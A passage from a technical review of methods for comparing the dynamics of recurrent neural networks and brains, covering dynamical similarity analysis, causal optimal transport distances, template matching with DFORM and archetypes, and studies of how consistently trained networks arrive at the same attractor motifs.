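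The last test compared a simple contracting map with relabelled copies of itself, using delay embedding as DSA normally does. The CSA score never rose above about 0.08, while the DSA distance, divided by the square root of the rank, reached 0.5 to 0.8. This version of DSA kept the main directions of the delay-embedded data but, unlike the original by Ostrow and colleagues, did not rescale them to equal variance. The original might therefore have done better, though rescaling can't undo a relabelling that bends the state space.

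In every test, the family supplied to CSA contained the true relabelling. The delay-embedding version also used the systems' update rules to generate data at new points, which is impossible with recordings from a brain. Godara and colleagues say they wanted to isolate the mathematical issue, not to provide a finished tool. Nobody knows which family to supply for a network of 256 units, but Godara and colleagues suggest invertible neural networks, which can represent a wide range of relabellings.

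The distance that Sutavani and Vaidya (2026) propose in *A Data-Driven Koopman-Behavioral Distance for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* has a similar limit. They stack short stretches of each system's measurements and compare the subspaces that these stretches mainly occupy, without fitting a matrix A. They prove that relabelling the states leaves the distance unchanged if the user relabels the measured functions in the same way, which again requires knowing the relabelling.

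### Is orthogonal alignment still useful?

Ostrow and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism in their original paper, where they wrote that C can be any invertible matrix if the goal is only to identify conjugacy. With that change, the distance between A₁ and A₂ is zero. But the score is then no longer a true metric, which many clustering and classification methods need.

This change deals with only one of the two objections. Allowing more alignments makes it easier to match equivalent systems, but also systems that aren't equivalent. In the example with two and three symbols, an alignment already exists, and allowing more can't remove it.

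Orthogonal alignment also has the advantage of detecting differences in temporary growth as well as in eigenvalues. After a push of (0, 1), the disturbance only shrinks in the first system, but in the second it spreads into the other coordinate, which climbs to 1.51 before it decays. A circuit that amplifies a disturbance this way could cross a boundary between two basins when a circuit that does not would stay put, so someone who cares about such responses would want the distance between A₁ and A₂ to be above zero. Huang and colleagues prove that only orthogonal changes of coordinates preserve a linear system's controllability in general, and give this as a reason to keep C orthogonal.

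A graded score can be useful for ranking models or comparing how much groups of networks vary, even if it proves nothing about conjugacy. Godara and colleagues accept that weaker kinds of similarity may be scientifically meaningful, but they object to treating them as evidence of conjugacy. On this view, Ostrow and colleagues claim too much when they describe the DSA score as a distance from conjugacy, but their tests still show that DSA is sensitive to dynamics.

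### Noise as part of the dynamics

DSA also ignores how noisy a system is. If one unit follows x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) plus noise, and another follows the same rule with ten times as much noise, DSA fits a factor of 0.9 to both. Yet the amount of noise determines how long a ring attractor can hold a direction accurately.

Measures of shape can take noise into account by comparing the covariance of the activity at each time as well as its average. In linear systems this covariance doesn't depend on the input, so it can separate systems even when researchers have chosen different inputs to make their average trajectories identical. But it can't always separate the effects of the dynamics from those of the noise. A unit that keeps 0.5 of its value at each step and receives noise of variance 0.75 has a variance of 1 at every step, and so does a unit that keeps 0.9 and receives noise of variance 0.19.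 Only the correlation between successive steps, which is 0.5 for the first unit and 0.9 for the second, distinguishes them.

*Comparing Noisy Neural Population Dynamics Using Optimal Transport Distances* (Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues, 2024) proposes a distance that includes these correlations across time. Optimal transport pairs the trajectories of one system with those of another so that the average squared gap between them is as small as possible. In the paper's version, called causal optimal transport, the pairing also can't use information from the future.

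They illustrate the restriction with two processes that start at 0 and last two steps. The first moves to a random value with a standard deviation of 0.5, then triples it. The second stays at 0, then jumps to a random value with a standard deviation of 1.5. The first could be a neuron that ramps up to its response, and the second could be a neuron that is silent until the last step.

Ordinary optimal transport can pair trajectories that end at the same value, so they differ only at the middle step and the distance is 0.5. This pairing requires knowing at the first step where the second process will jump. The causal version does not allow that, so the two end points are independent and the distance is √(0.25 + 2.25 + 2.25), or about 2.2. (Nejatbakhsh and colleagues print a formula that gives 1.6, because it includes the final variance once where their definition includes it twice.) As the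 first step of the first process gets smaller, the ordinary distance shrinks towards zero while the causal distance remains large.

The researchers then made a harder version of Ostrow and colleagues' test of three decision systems. They matched the systems' average trajectories and adjusted the noise so that the covariances at every time matched too. Procrustes distance and the measure based on covariances at single times could not separate the three systems, but the causal distance could. DSA could too when its delays and rank were well chosen, but it sometimes failed when they were not.

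DSA and the causal distance also agreed on a model of motor cortex, in which activity builds up in output-null directions before it rotates into output-potent ones. The researchers compared this model with a system that had only the output activity. As they reduced the preparatory activity, the other two measures fell towards zero, while DSA and the causal distance still showed a difference. Comparing memory motifs requires this sensitivity, because a stored direction may account for little of the total activity and have no effect on the output until the go signal.

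The methods disagreed on two image generators, versions 1-1 and 1-2 of Stable Diffusion. These turn noise into a picture over many steps, so each prompt defines a noisy dynamical system. The researchers generated three sets of 60 trajectories for each model and each of ten prompts, such as "bird" and "car". The causal distance was smaller between sets with the same prompt than between sets with different prompts, while DSA and Procrustes distance did not show this pattern. The measure based on covariances at single times also distinguished the prompts, so the useful information was probably in the shape of the noise rather than its order over time.

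The causal distance uses only averages and covariances, so it may miss differences between systems whose noise isn't Gaussian. It needs many trials, because ten dimensions over 100 steps give a covariance matrix with about 500,000 distinct entries. It allows only rotations and reflections between the two state spaces, so a harmless bend in a ring attractor would register as a difference. In its usual form it compares average trajectories, so two identical networks with different inputs would again look different. Users can give the averages zero weight, but this removes the effect of inputs only in linear systems.

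### What to check before reading a score as shared computation

A user should first decide what "the same" has to mean. If the claim is about conjugacy, an orthogonal distance can't establish it. If the claim is about responses to disturbances, a comparison of eigenvalues isn't enough. Huang and colleagues calculate a quantity that helps with this choice:

‖AAᵀ − AᵀA‖_F²

When this value is zero for both systems, the orthogonal distance depends only on the eigenvalues, and the choice hardly matters. The value is zero for diag(0.9, 0.5) and 2.32 for the matrix A₂ above. It was about 2.5 for the odour-tracking networks, so temporary growth could matter there.

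The fitted models also have to be good enough to compare. Behrad and colleagues warn that too high a rank adds spurious patterns to the comparison and too low a rank loses information. Huang and colleagues recommend checking that each model, on data it wasn't fitted to, predicts the next step better than repeating the current one would. They then choose the rank at which further increases stop helping much. According to Sutavani and Vaidya, the measured functions, their scaling, the length of history and the rank should be the same for every system compared, because otherwise a difference in the description can look like a difference in the dynamics. A conclusion that holds for only one choice of delays and rank probably isn't about the networks.

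A score also needs a baseline. Huang and colleagues suggest splitting one system's recording in half and measuring the distance between the halves. In their simulations, this distance was about as large as the distance between separate recordings of the same system and much smaller than the distance between different systems. The exception was the input distance from ordinary regression, which was about as large between two halves of a recording as between different systems. This exposed the faulty estimate of B. Comparing two networks known to have different attractors tests the opposite case, whether the score can be high when the dynamics differ.

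If inputs vary during the recording, the analysis should include them and a check that they vary enough. For the rats, Huang and colleagues confirmed that the recent history of the pulse counts varied in at least six independent directions, to match the rank of the model. If an input is a linear function of the state, no regression can separate the two, however much the input varies. Untrained networks with the same inputs are a useful control here too.

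A low distance is a reason to look for a shared motif, and a search for fixed points can test whether the systems share one if the network's equations are available. For a brain, Huang and colleagues suggest giving the circuit and its model the same known pulse, such as an optogenetic stimulus, and comparing their responses. The responses would differ if the two systems agree only along their usual trajectories.

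## Can a motif be located by matching a network to a simple template?

Fixed-point searches can miss cycles, and simulations can't find saddles. Template matching tries to avoid both problems by starting with a template, a small system whose attractors are already known. Researchers learn a mapping from the network's states to the template's states under which the two systems move alike, then reverse the mapping to find the corresponding attractors in the network.

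Take a network of two units with activities h₁ and h₂, and write a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. Suppose that

da/dt = a − a³
db/dt = −b

The template is dy/dt = y − y³, which has stable points at −1 and 1 and an unstable point at 0. Setting y = a matches it to the network. To find the network state that corresponds to y = 1, we set a = 1 and b = 0, which gives (0.71, 0.71). The template locates the unstable point just as easily. The point y = 0 corresponds to (0, 0), which is a saddle because it attracts nearby states along b and repels them along a.

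### Comparing directions of flow

Nobody knows the right relabelling for a real network in advance, so Chen and colleagues train a neural network to find it. Their method, DFORM, works with vector fields, which assign a velocity to every state, and searches for a diffeomorphism, a smooth relabelling whose inverse is also smooth.

Relabelling the states changes their velocities too. If the network follows dx/dt = f(x) and φ is the relabelling, the velocity in the new coordinates is J(x)f(x), where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of φ. This vector field is called the pushforward of f. Suppose a point moves round a circle with velocity (−y, x), and φ stretches the first coordinate by four. In the new coordinates (X, Y), the point moves round an ellipse with velocity (−4Y, X/4).

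Two systems are smoothly orbitally equivalent if some diffeomorphism satisfies

J(x)f(x) = c(x) g(φ(x)), with c(x) > 0

Here g is the vector field of the other system, and c lets the two systems move at different speeds along matching paths. A system that goes round the same oval twice as fast, with velocity (−8Y, X/2), is therefore equivalent to the circle, with c = ½. The two are not conjugate, because relabelling states cannot change how long a full turn takes. Conjugacy is the stricter relation, and Godara and colleagues use it to compare systems.

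DFORM scales the pushforward and the target velocity to length 1 before comparing them, so only their directions count. For a system with n dimensions, the loss at each state is

(2/n)(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two directions. Training minimises the average loss over states sampled from both systems. The final score is the average of cos θ, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 if every direction is reversed.

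Chen and colleagues calculate the score once in each system's coordinates and keep the lower value. In *DFORM*, an earlier version of the method, Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2024) had found that training sometimes squeezed a system with one fixed point into a small part of a system with three. Sampling only from the system with one fixed point would then give a high score, even though two of the other system's fixed points had no match.

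DFORM relabels a state by applying a linear map and then letting the result drift for one unit of time under a neural ODE, a differential equation whose velocities come from a small neural network. Running the equation backwards reverses the drift, except for numerical error. The drift can't reflect the state space, so the linear map handles reflections as well as rotations and scaling. Training usually fits the linear map first and then adjusts both parts, with optional penalties for unnecessary distortion. The largest experiment compared two 100-dimensional systems and took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

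When the template has fewer dimensions than the network, as it usually does, DFORM maps all the network's coordinates to new ones but requires only the first few to follow the template. Another term in the loss penalizes flow that leaves the surface where the remaining coordinates are zero. This surface is flat in the new coordinates but can be curved in the network's own.

### Finding saddles and cycles

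DFORM compares velocities at sampled states without running the network, so it doesn't matter whether trajectories approach the motif or leave it. It also doesn't need a cycle's period, because it ignores speed.

Chen and colleagues tested this on two 18-dimensional systems. They built one by joining a two-dimensional system, with two stable points and two saddles on a circle, to a 16-unit RNN with a single resting state. They then rotated the state space so that every coordinate mixed the two parts. DFORM matched the combined system to the two-dimensional template with a similarity above 0.9, and the stable points and saddles it mapped back to the combined system were very close to their true positions.

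The other system contained a cycle that attracts along some directions and repels along others. It had no attractors, and plots of simulated trajectories showed no obvious structure. After about 1,000 rounds of training, DFORM reached near-perfect similarity and recovered the cycle.

These tests were easier than finding an unknown motif in a trained network. Each template was an exact copy of part of the system, and a rotation was enough to recover it, so DFORM used only its linear map. The researchers also sampled only near the known circle, between 0.8 and 1.2 times its radius. Someone looking for an unknown saddle cycle wouldn't know where to sample.

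Poor sampling can put a motif in the wrong place. Suppose every sampled state in the two-unit example has a between −0.5 and 0.5. The relabelling y = 2a then matches the template's directions perfectly, because both systems move away from 0 throughout this range. But converting the template's attractor at y = 1 back to a gives a = 0.5, when the network's attractor is actually at a = 1.

Chen and colleagues saw similar errors in RNNs with 16 to 128 units, whose weights they constructed rather than trained. Some runs aligned the dynamics around the origin well but misplaced the other fixed points. The researchers trained each map five times and kept the run that placed the fixed points best, which requires already knowing where the fixed points are. A safer check is to compute the network's speed at the proposed point, or to start an ordinary fixed-point search from it.

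Locating a fixed point correctly doesn't establish its stability either. If we change db/dt = −b to db/dt = +b in the two-unit network, the match with the template stays perfect, but all three fixed points now repel along b, so the template's attractors are saddles in the network. Researchers therefore still need to compute the Jacobian at each fixed point they recover.

Samples far from any fixed point provide little evidence for a particular template. Near a state that is moving, a change of coordinates can straighten any smooth flow into parallel lines, by a standard theorem. A flexible change of coordinates could therefore match a brief stretch of movement in one system to one in almost any other. This is especially a problem in short task periods, when the state may never get close to the attractor.

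### What counts as a high score?

Even equivalent systems don't always score 1, because training may not find the right relabelling. In 2024, Chen and colleagues compared 64-unit RNNs with rotated copies of themselves and got an average similarity of 0.925. They also compared 32-dimensional linear systems, where the correct answer depends on how many directions grow and how many decay. Equivalent systems that differed in whether they rotated scored 0.92 on average. For systems without rotation, the score depended on how many directions had the same stability:

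| Directions with the same stability | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 |
| 75% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.52 |
| 25% | 0.12 |
| 0% | −0.09 |

The ranking is sensible, but a score of 0.84 is possible even when a quarter of the directions have the wrong stability. A single such direction could determine whether a memory keeps or loses an item.

The nonlinear part of the map can improve the match. Chen and colleagues aligned two versions of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model with one stable cycle. The two versions' cycles have different shapes, and the similarity rose from 0.904 with a linear map alone to 0.971 with the full map.

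Chen and colleagues also compared a line attractor with four altered versions of it. Two had a single stable point, and two had a pair of stable points with a saddle between them. Similarity was almost perfect within each pair and much lower between pairs, but the line attractor was quite similar to both. They regard this as an advantage, because systems on either side of a small bifurcation can behave alike. It also means that two systems with a high similarity score may have different attractors.

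### Trained networks and brain scans

The 2024 version included a test on networks trained to remember a location on a circle and respond with that location rotated by an angle that depended on a context signal. In ten networks the signal arrived as an ordinary input, and in another ten it changed the connection weights. Chen and colleagues compared the networks' dynamics during the response period.

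A shape measure based on correlations between trajectories clearly separated the two designs, while DFORM gave most of the networks high similarity scores regardless of design. Most of them had a ring of slow states connecting stable fixed points, but the number of fixed points varied, so the networks were not all strictly equivalent. The high scores reflect the resemblance between their rings. The experiment compared pairs of whole networks and did not use a template to locate the rings.

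Chen and colleagues used a template on 30 models of the resting human brain. Each model was fitted to one person's functional MRI recordings and had one unit for each of 100 brain regions. Earlier simulations had shown stable cycles in 11 of the models. DFORM compared every model with a simple circular cycle, using only a linear map and sampling the states that each model visits under a little noise.

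The models with cycles were highly similar to the template, with a sharp boundary at a similarity of about 0.8, and most of the others scored lower. Some models without a stable cycle also scored high, perhaps because their flow has a similar shape, so a high score doesn't prove that a cycle exists. When half the samples came from a broad distribution around the origin, the match was worse and the two groups were harder to tell apart. The cycles were stable, and simulation had already found them, so this test shows that the method agrees with an existing one, not that it can find hidden saddles.

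### Why speed matters for memory

Ignoring speed helps when comparing cycles, but it hides how long a memory lasts. On the drifting ring from earlier, a memory at angle φ from the stable point moves at speed ε sin φ. At ε = 0.01 per second, a memory that starts at 90 degrees moves by less than one degree in 1.6 seconds. At ε = 10 per second, it is lost almost immediately. The drift has the same direction in both cases, so DFORM's usual loss can't distinguish the good memory from the useless one. On an ideal ring the speed is zero, so there is no direction to compare. Chen and colleagues provide a version of the loss that includes speed and expect it to suit continuous attractors, but their published tests leave speed out.

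Ságodi and Park (2025), in *Dynamical Archetype Analysis*, keep the speed by comparing trajectories. Their library of templates, which they call archetypes, contains a single fixed point, a pair of stable points, a line attractor with two ends, a ring attractor and a limit cycle. For each archetype, the method:

1. takes the first state of a recorded trajectory and maps it into the archetype;
2. runs the archetype for as long as the recording lasts;
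3. maps the resulting path back and measures its average squared distance from the recording.

The map is again a neural ODE, trained to make this distance small. The method then measures the remaining distance and the map's complexity, which is the average difference between its slopes and those of a map that changes nothing. A good archetype should need little distortion and leave little error.

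Because the comparison covers a limited time, a slow ring can count as a ring attractor even if only a few of its states are true fixed points. With ε = 0.01, the archetype would fit well over 1.6 seconds but badly over five minutes, because the memory that started at 90 degrees would drift by 84 degrees in that time. The length of the recording therefore determines what the method can tell apart. Ságodi and Park argue that the recording should last as long as the network's task.

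They tested the method on rings they had bent, made noisy or broken with small changes to the flow, and on RNNs trained to track heading from angular velocity. All matched the ring archetype well, and several oscillators matched the limit cycle best. DSA did not clearly make these matches.

A system with two separate line attractors best matched the archetype with two stable points, because both have two alternatives. That match leaves out the continuous value that the line attractors can also store. When every archetype fits badly, either the library lacks the right one or the map isn't flexible enough. Ságodi and Park acknowledge that training the maps takes more computation than existing methods, and that the archetypes are not currently compositional. They can run two archetypes side by side as one system, but this doesn't describe a network that uses one motif after another.

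### Matching without trajectories or templates

Two other methods work from less complete data. Friedman, Moriel and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Nonlinear Dynamics via Smooth Prototype Equivalences*, match separate states and their velocities to a template, without needing to follow any state over time. Gosztolai, Peach and colleagues (2025), in *MARBLE*, use no template and compare small pieces of the flow. The four methods differ in what they need and return:

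| Method | Needs | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| DFORM | both systems' equations | similarity score and location |
| Dynamical archetype analysis | recorded trajectories | distance and complexity for each archetype, and location |
| Smooth prototype equivalences | recorded states and velocities | best-fitting label and location |
| MARBLE | recordings grouped by condition | distance between systems or conditions |

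Friedman and colleagues designed their method for gene activity in single cells, which can't be followed over time because measuring a cell destroys it. The method compares directions of flow much as DFORM does, using an invertible neural network as the map. It labels each system with the template that gives the lowest loss. In one test, the four templates were a fixed point and a cycle, each with clockwise or anticlockwise motion. With 50 noisy samples from a two-dimensional system, the method chose correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

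In a six-variable model of a genetic circuit, it also separated systems that oscillate from those that settle. With only two of the six variables, it was 89% accurate, compared with 87% for an earlier method.

The method assigns a label even if none of the templates is right. When Friedman and colleagues repeatedly fitted each template to random halves of the data, the cycle stayed in nearly the same place if the template was right but moved much more if it was wrong. The same check could reveal a poor match in DFORM.

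A more serious limit for memory motifs is that Friedman and colleagues assume the dynamics survive small changes to the equations, but line and ring attractors do not. When Ságodi and Park applied the method to bent and broken rings, the method placed the ring far from its true position. One likely reason is that velocities near a ring are so small that their directions carry little information.

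MARBLE can find a change in dynamics without a list of possible attractors. It uses a neural network to summarise the flow around each recorded state as a short list of numbers. Each condition then has a distribution of these summaries, and the distance between two distributions measures how much the conditions' local flows differ. The user has to group trials that follow the same dynamics, but doesn't have to say which groups should be similar.

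Gosztolai and colleagues applied MARBLE to RNNs trained to report whether a stimulus appeared in both of two periods. They then ran the networks with weaker stimuli. MARBLE's distances divided the nonzero stimulus strengths into two groups, and the boundary between them coincided with a bifurcation that made the networks fail. This method resembles input interpolation but uses recorded activity instead of the equations. An analysis that aligned trajectories with linear maps did not detect the effect of stimulus strength.

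MARBLE's cloud of local pieces doesn't show how the pieces fit together. For example, suppose a system's states move along a row of identical valleys, each with an attractor at the bottom. Two valleys can store one bit and four can store two, but the local pieces are the same in both systems and occur in nearly the same proportions, so MARBLE should give the two systems a distance close to zero. MARBLE can suggest where a motif changes, but researchers need another method to identify the attractors involved.

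### The missing test on a multitask network

None of these papers checks its method against a motif that a fixed-point search had already found in a multitask network. Each trained network in their tests performed a single task, and the templates whose locations were known precisely came from systems the researchers had built themselves.

The networks of Driscoll and colleagues would be suitable for testing this method because their inputs are constant within each task period, as DFORM requires. In the memory period of ReactCategoryPro, for example, the network stores a category in one of two point attractors. A researcher could leave the attractors' known positions out of the fit, sample states from ordinary trials, and fit templates that have one stable point, two stable points or a ring. The template with two points should fit best, and its attractors should match the positions of the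 known ones. The predicted saddle between them would be a harder test, because ordinary trials may rarely pass near it.

The ring in MemoryPro would test whether a method can cope with slow drift, so matching it would require archetype analysis or the version of DFORM that includes speed. The network's size could be a problem. For 256 units, DFORM's full map would have 591,360 adjustable parameters, enough to distort the flow severely if the samples cover only a small part of the state space.

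Matching the dynamics in two tasks to the same template wouldn't be enough to show reuse, because two separate rings would match it equally well. The rings would also have to lie in nearly the same part of state space, or move smoothly from one location to the other as the rule input changes.

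## Do different networks and brains arrive at the same motifs?

A fixed-point search explains only the network that researchers run it on. The explanation may not apply to a network with different starting weights or another architecture. That depends on how many solutions the task has and which ones training tends to find. When neuroscientists use trained RNNs as models of the brain, the brain must also have reached the same solution for the explanation to apply.

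### Thousands of networks, three tasks

The main evidence for a common solution comes from *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues. They combined four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of a penalty on large weights to get 96 designs. They trained each design from 30 random starts, which gave 2,880 networks per task. The tasks were the three-bit memory, generating sine waves at a requested frequency, and adding up over time whichever of two noisy inputs a cue selected.

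They first compared the shape of the activity, using a relative of CKA that finds combinations of units in one network whose activity correlates strongly with that of combinations in another. The networks grouped by architecture and activation function. On the adding task, a trained tanh network could be more similar to an untrained network than to a trained ReLU network.

The fixed points were much more alike. For the three-bit memory, the researchers started each network 100 times from states close to each fixed point and recorded where the state went. The resulting table of routes between fixed points doesn't depend on where the points lie or how the activity is shaped. The tables were very similar across all the architectures, with eight stable points for the memories and saddles that lead from one stable point to another. On the sine-wave task, the networks had one slightly unstable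 fixed point for each requested frequency, with a rotation speed close to that frequency.

The adding task gave a more mixed result. All the architectures used the same strategy, based on an approximate line attractor, but the arrangement of points along it still differed between tanh and ReLU networks. Plain RNNs added up the input along a single direction with an eigenvalue near 1, while the gated architectures had many such directions.

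The tables can only be compared if two networks have the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the three-bit networks with an unusual number, which were less than 10% of the total. This favours agreement, because the discarded networks were the most likely to have found another solution. Still, more than 90% of the networks had the same number of fixed points, which is itself some evidence of agreement.

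The three-bit task also allows little variety, because the network has to output all three bits throughout the trial. Its states must therefore fall into eight groups that produce different outputs, but the task doesn't require those groups to be attractors.

### Solutions that ordinary training misses

In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan looked for networks that solve familiar tasks in unfamiliar ways. They trained a reference network, then trained another on the same task with a penalty for resembling it, measured by how well a linear map can predict the reference network's activity from the new network's. They left out the activity that drives the outputs, since two networks that give the same answers have to share it. The direction of the prediction matters because, if the penalty had measured how well the reference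 network predicts the new one, the new network could have kept a full copy of the usual solution, hidden among irrelevant activity.

For comparison, they trained 40 ordinary networks per task, ten at each of four scales of starting weights. On the adding task and MemoryPro, the ordinary networks all developed the familiar line and ring attractors, but the penalised networks did not. On the three-bit task, one penalised network had no stable fixed point at any of the eight memories, and another had an unstable fixed point at each. On MemoryPro, a line of unstable fixed points replaced the ring, and the activity pattern encoding the angle kept rotating during the delay.

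The penalised networks were usually slightly less accurate than the ordinary networks under the conditions they had been trained in. On MemoryPro, however, one of them did clearly better than the ordinary networks when noise was heavy and the memory period was long, and clearly worse when the memory period was short. This would be hard to explain if it were still using a ring attractor in a less obvious form. The agreement among thousands of ordinary networks therefore results partly from how people train them.

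### One task, several mechanisms

On some tasks, ordinary training alone produces varied solutions. Murray (*Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic*, 2025) trained networks of 100 units to add three numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and report whether the total was divisible by 3. Each number arrived as a brief pulse. Murray varied the activation function, the units' time constant and the noise, and trained five networks for each combination, 90 in all.

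Some of the networks used a phase code, which stores information in the timing of an oscillation. The state moves round a cycle, and each pulse pushes it forwards or backwards by an amount that depends on the number the pulse represents but hardly on when it arrives. In an idealised version, the pulses for 0, 1 and 2 shift the phase by 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The inputs 2, 2 and 2 shift it by 720 degrees, or two full turns, so the state ends where it would have been without any pulses. The inputs 1, 2 and 2 leave it 240 degrees ahead of that point.

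Other networks had no such cycle:

| Solution | What the network's state does |
|---|---|
| Hexagon | jumps clockwise between point attractors arranged in a hexagon |
| Lattice | jumps between point attractors arranged in a grid |
| Line | moves along a row of attractors |
| Star | oscillates fast and ends in one of nine groups, not three |

A cycle and a row of point attractors are different motifs by any definition used so far, since no relabelling of states turns one into the other. The networks still give the same answers, because the total of three numbers is never more than 6 and a row of attractors can be long enough to count that far.

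Testing the networks on longer sequences might distinguish the solutions. With a fourth number the total can reach 8, which takes a line beyond the totals it was trained on, while a cycle repeats. Nobody has reported this test on these networks, but *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes the same approach on other tasks. The researchers tested networks outside their training conditions and linked the patterns of success and failure to particular dynamical objects. They sorted the solutions to each task into a handful of types, and in a network of two neurons they traced the type of solution back to the initial connections.

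Scoring may partly explain why this arithmetic task allows several mechanisms when the three-bit memory nearly always gives one. The arithmetic networks were scored only on the last three of 50 time steps, so for most of the trial they could do anything that kept the total recoverable. The three-bit networks had to output their memories throughout the trial. Training arithmetic networks to output the running remainder after every pulse would test the scoring explanation. The ease of the arithmetic task can't alone explain the difference, because the three-bit memory is easy too.

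In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, networks trained on the same task and loss function differed internally from one run to the next. Only some features mostly persisted, such as the relative independence of the units behind the slow theta rhythm. The researchers conclude that a feature seen in one run may be an accident of that run.

### What makes solutions more or less varied

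Huang, Singh and colleagues measured this variety, which they call degeneracy, in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 plain RNNs on four tasks: a flip-flop memory, generating sine waves, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and tracking a position from speed and direction. For each condition, they trained 50 networks to about the same error, then compared their dynamics, weights and behaviour. They measured differences in dynamics by the average DSA distance between pairs of networks, and differences in weights by how far apart two weight matrices remained after reordering the units to match as well as possible. To compare behaviour, they ran the networks on trials or delays twice as long as in training and measured how much the errors varied between networks.

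| Change | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights | Variety in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | falls | rises | falls |
| Stronger feature learning | falls | rises | rises |
| Larger network | falls | falls | falls |
| Low-rank or sparse weights | falls | falls | falls |

In feature learning, a network reshapes its internal activity during training instead of relying on the random patterns it started with. The researchers made tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay, or requiring an extra output. In the comparison task, for example, the networks had to report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign, and they developed additional line attractors.

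Weights can grow more varied while dynamics grow more alike, because different weight matrices can produce equivalent dynamics. The matrix diag(0.9, 0.5) and the one with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7) have a DSA distance of zero, but their weights remain 0.4 apart however the units are reordered.

Huang, Singh and colleagues found that increasing network size reliably reduced the variety of dynamics only when they scaled the networks in a way that held feature learning constant. Larger networks normally change less during training, which can make their dynamics more varied, so just adding units to an ordinary RNN may have the opposite effect.

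Stronger feature learning also made the networks' dynamics more similar, but it made their behaviour differ more on longer trials. The researchers suspect that the networks overfit to the trial lengths used in training. Approximate ring attractors that drift at different speeds would have this effect.

*Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (Mai and Clarke, 2026) adds weaker evidence that tasks shape dynamics. Mai and Clarke used 100 reservoir networks to control simulated walking and swimming bodies. The ten best networks had similar dynamics despite differences in their wiring, while the dynamics of the ten worst varied. But each network had only one training run, so the ranking may have been due to chance.

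In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai and colleagues trained LSTMs on 43 visual memory tasks, with either images or symbols as input. They then froze the recurrent weights learned from symbols and trained new input and output layers for images. Measured by DSA, the resulting dynamics differed from those of image-trained networks no more than those networks differed from one another. Random recurrent weights gave very different dynamics. The reverse swap did not fully work, because weights learned from images still produced dynamics outside the normal range when given symbols. The trials were only six frames long, which gives DSA little data, and the researchers left the analysis of fixed points for later work.

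### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Maheswaranathan and colleagues asked whether networks have the same fixed points with the same routes between them. An average DSA distance also depends on how fast states decay and in what pattern. If two networks both stored three bits in eight attractors, but one settled in two steps and the other in ten, they would have the same routes but a DSA distance above zero. The degeneracy study measures how far apart solutions are, not how many kinds there are. Its average distance could fall even if all the networks had the same attractors from the start, or if two kinds remained at the end.

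The arithmetic networks have different kinds of attractors, which conflicts with the general claim that a task determines its motifs. The penalised networks also conflict with it, although researchers would find those only by looking for them. The evidence supports the narrower claim that for some tasks, including several of the most used in the field, ordinary training nearly always produces the same fixed points. For a new task, researchers need to train many networks to check whether this holds.

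### What a brain might prefer

Brains don't learn by the methods engineers use, and they have their own constraints. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) asked which solutions to a simple memory task are best when a network has to keep its weights small, its activity low, or its answers robust to noise.

A small example shows why these aims diverge. Suppose a linear network receives the number 1 and has to output it two steps later. It could use a single unit that keeps its value, x(t+1) = x(t), or a chain of three units, each of which passes ten times its value to the next and keeps nothing. In the chain, the input sets the first unit to 0.01, the second unit reaches 0.1 one step later, and the third reaches 1 the step after that.

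| | Single unit | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 200 |
| Sum of squared activity up to the answer | 3 | 1.01 |
| Error in the answer if noise adds 0.01 at the start | 0.01 | 1 |

The single unit is a line attractor, while the chain has zero as its only resting state and holds the memory in transient activity. The chain uses less activity, but it needs large weights and is very sensitive to noise. Qian and Pehlevan prove that this trade-off holds for every linear network. For a delay of length τ, the total squared activity times the total squared sensitivity to noise is at least τ².

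They then trained tanh networks to remember one of two stimuli. When training prioritized small weights, the networks stored the stimulus in two stable fixed points, as they do after ordinary training. When training prioritized low activity strongly enough, the stable fixed points disappeared and the networks used timed transients instead. Ordinary training tends towards small weights, which helps explain why it so often produces attractors.

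To find out where a real circuit lies, Qian and Pehlevan used recordings from the anterior lateral motor cortex of mice that had to remember a cue for left or right and respond after a go signal. They trained networks to reproduce one summary of the recordings, the average activity along the direction that separates left from right. They fitted this average only until just after the go signal, then tested the networks on the response period.

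Networks at both extremes failed it. The signal died away too quickly when training prioritized low activity, and didn't die away at all when training prioritized small weights. An intermediate balance worked best. The networks also needed noise during training to hold the choice when the go signal came late. In networks with lower activity, pushes along directions that account for little of the activity could reverse the choice, as earlier work had reported in this part of the mouse brain.

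The match is qualitative, and other costs might produce it too. But it gives a reason to doubt that the brain uses the simplest attractor solution. It also suggests that analyses that keep only the main directions of activity, as DSA usually does, could discard the directions that matter most for the choice. The 2025 paper on alternative solutions cites similar evidence from Pagan and colleagues, who found that RNNs trained on a context-dependent decision covered only one small part of the range of solutions compatible with neural recordings.

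### Shared subspaces in monkeys

If brains reuse motifs, their activity should be similar in tasks that share parts. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (*Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, 2025) tested this with two monkeys that had learned three such tasks. The monkeys saw an object that varied in shape from a "bunny" to a "tee" and in colour from red to green, and they answered by looking at one of four targets.

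| Task | Judge the | Look along |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | shape | axis 1 (upper left or lower right) |
| C1 | colour | axis 1 |
| C2 | colour | axis 2 (upper right or lower left) |

C1 therefore combines the judgement from C2 with the response from S1. The task changed without a cue whenever a monkey got at least 70% of trials right, so the monkey had to work out the new task from its rewards. The researchers recorded 1,081 neurons in five brain regions, 480 of them in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

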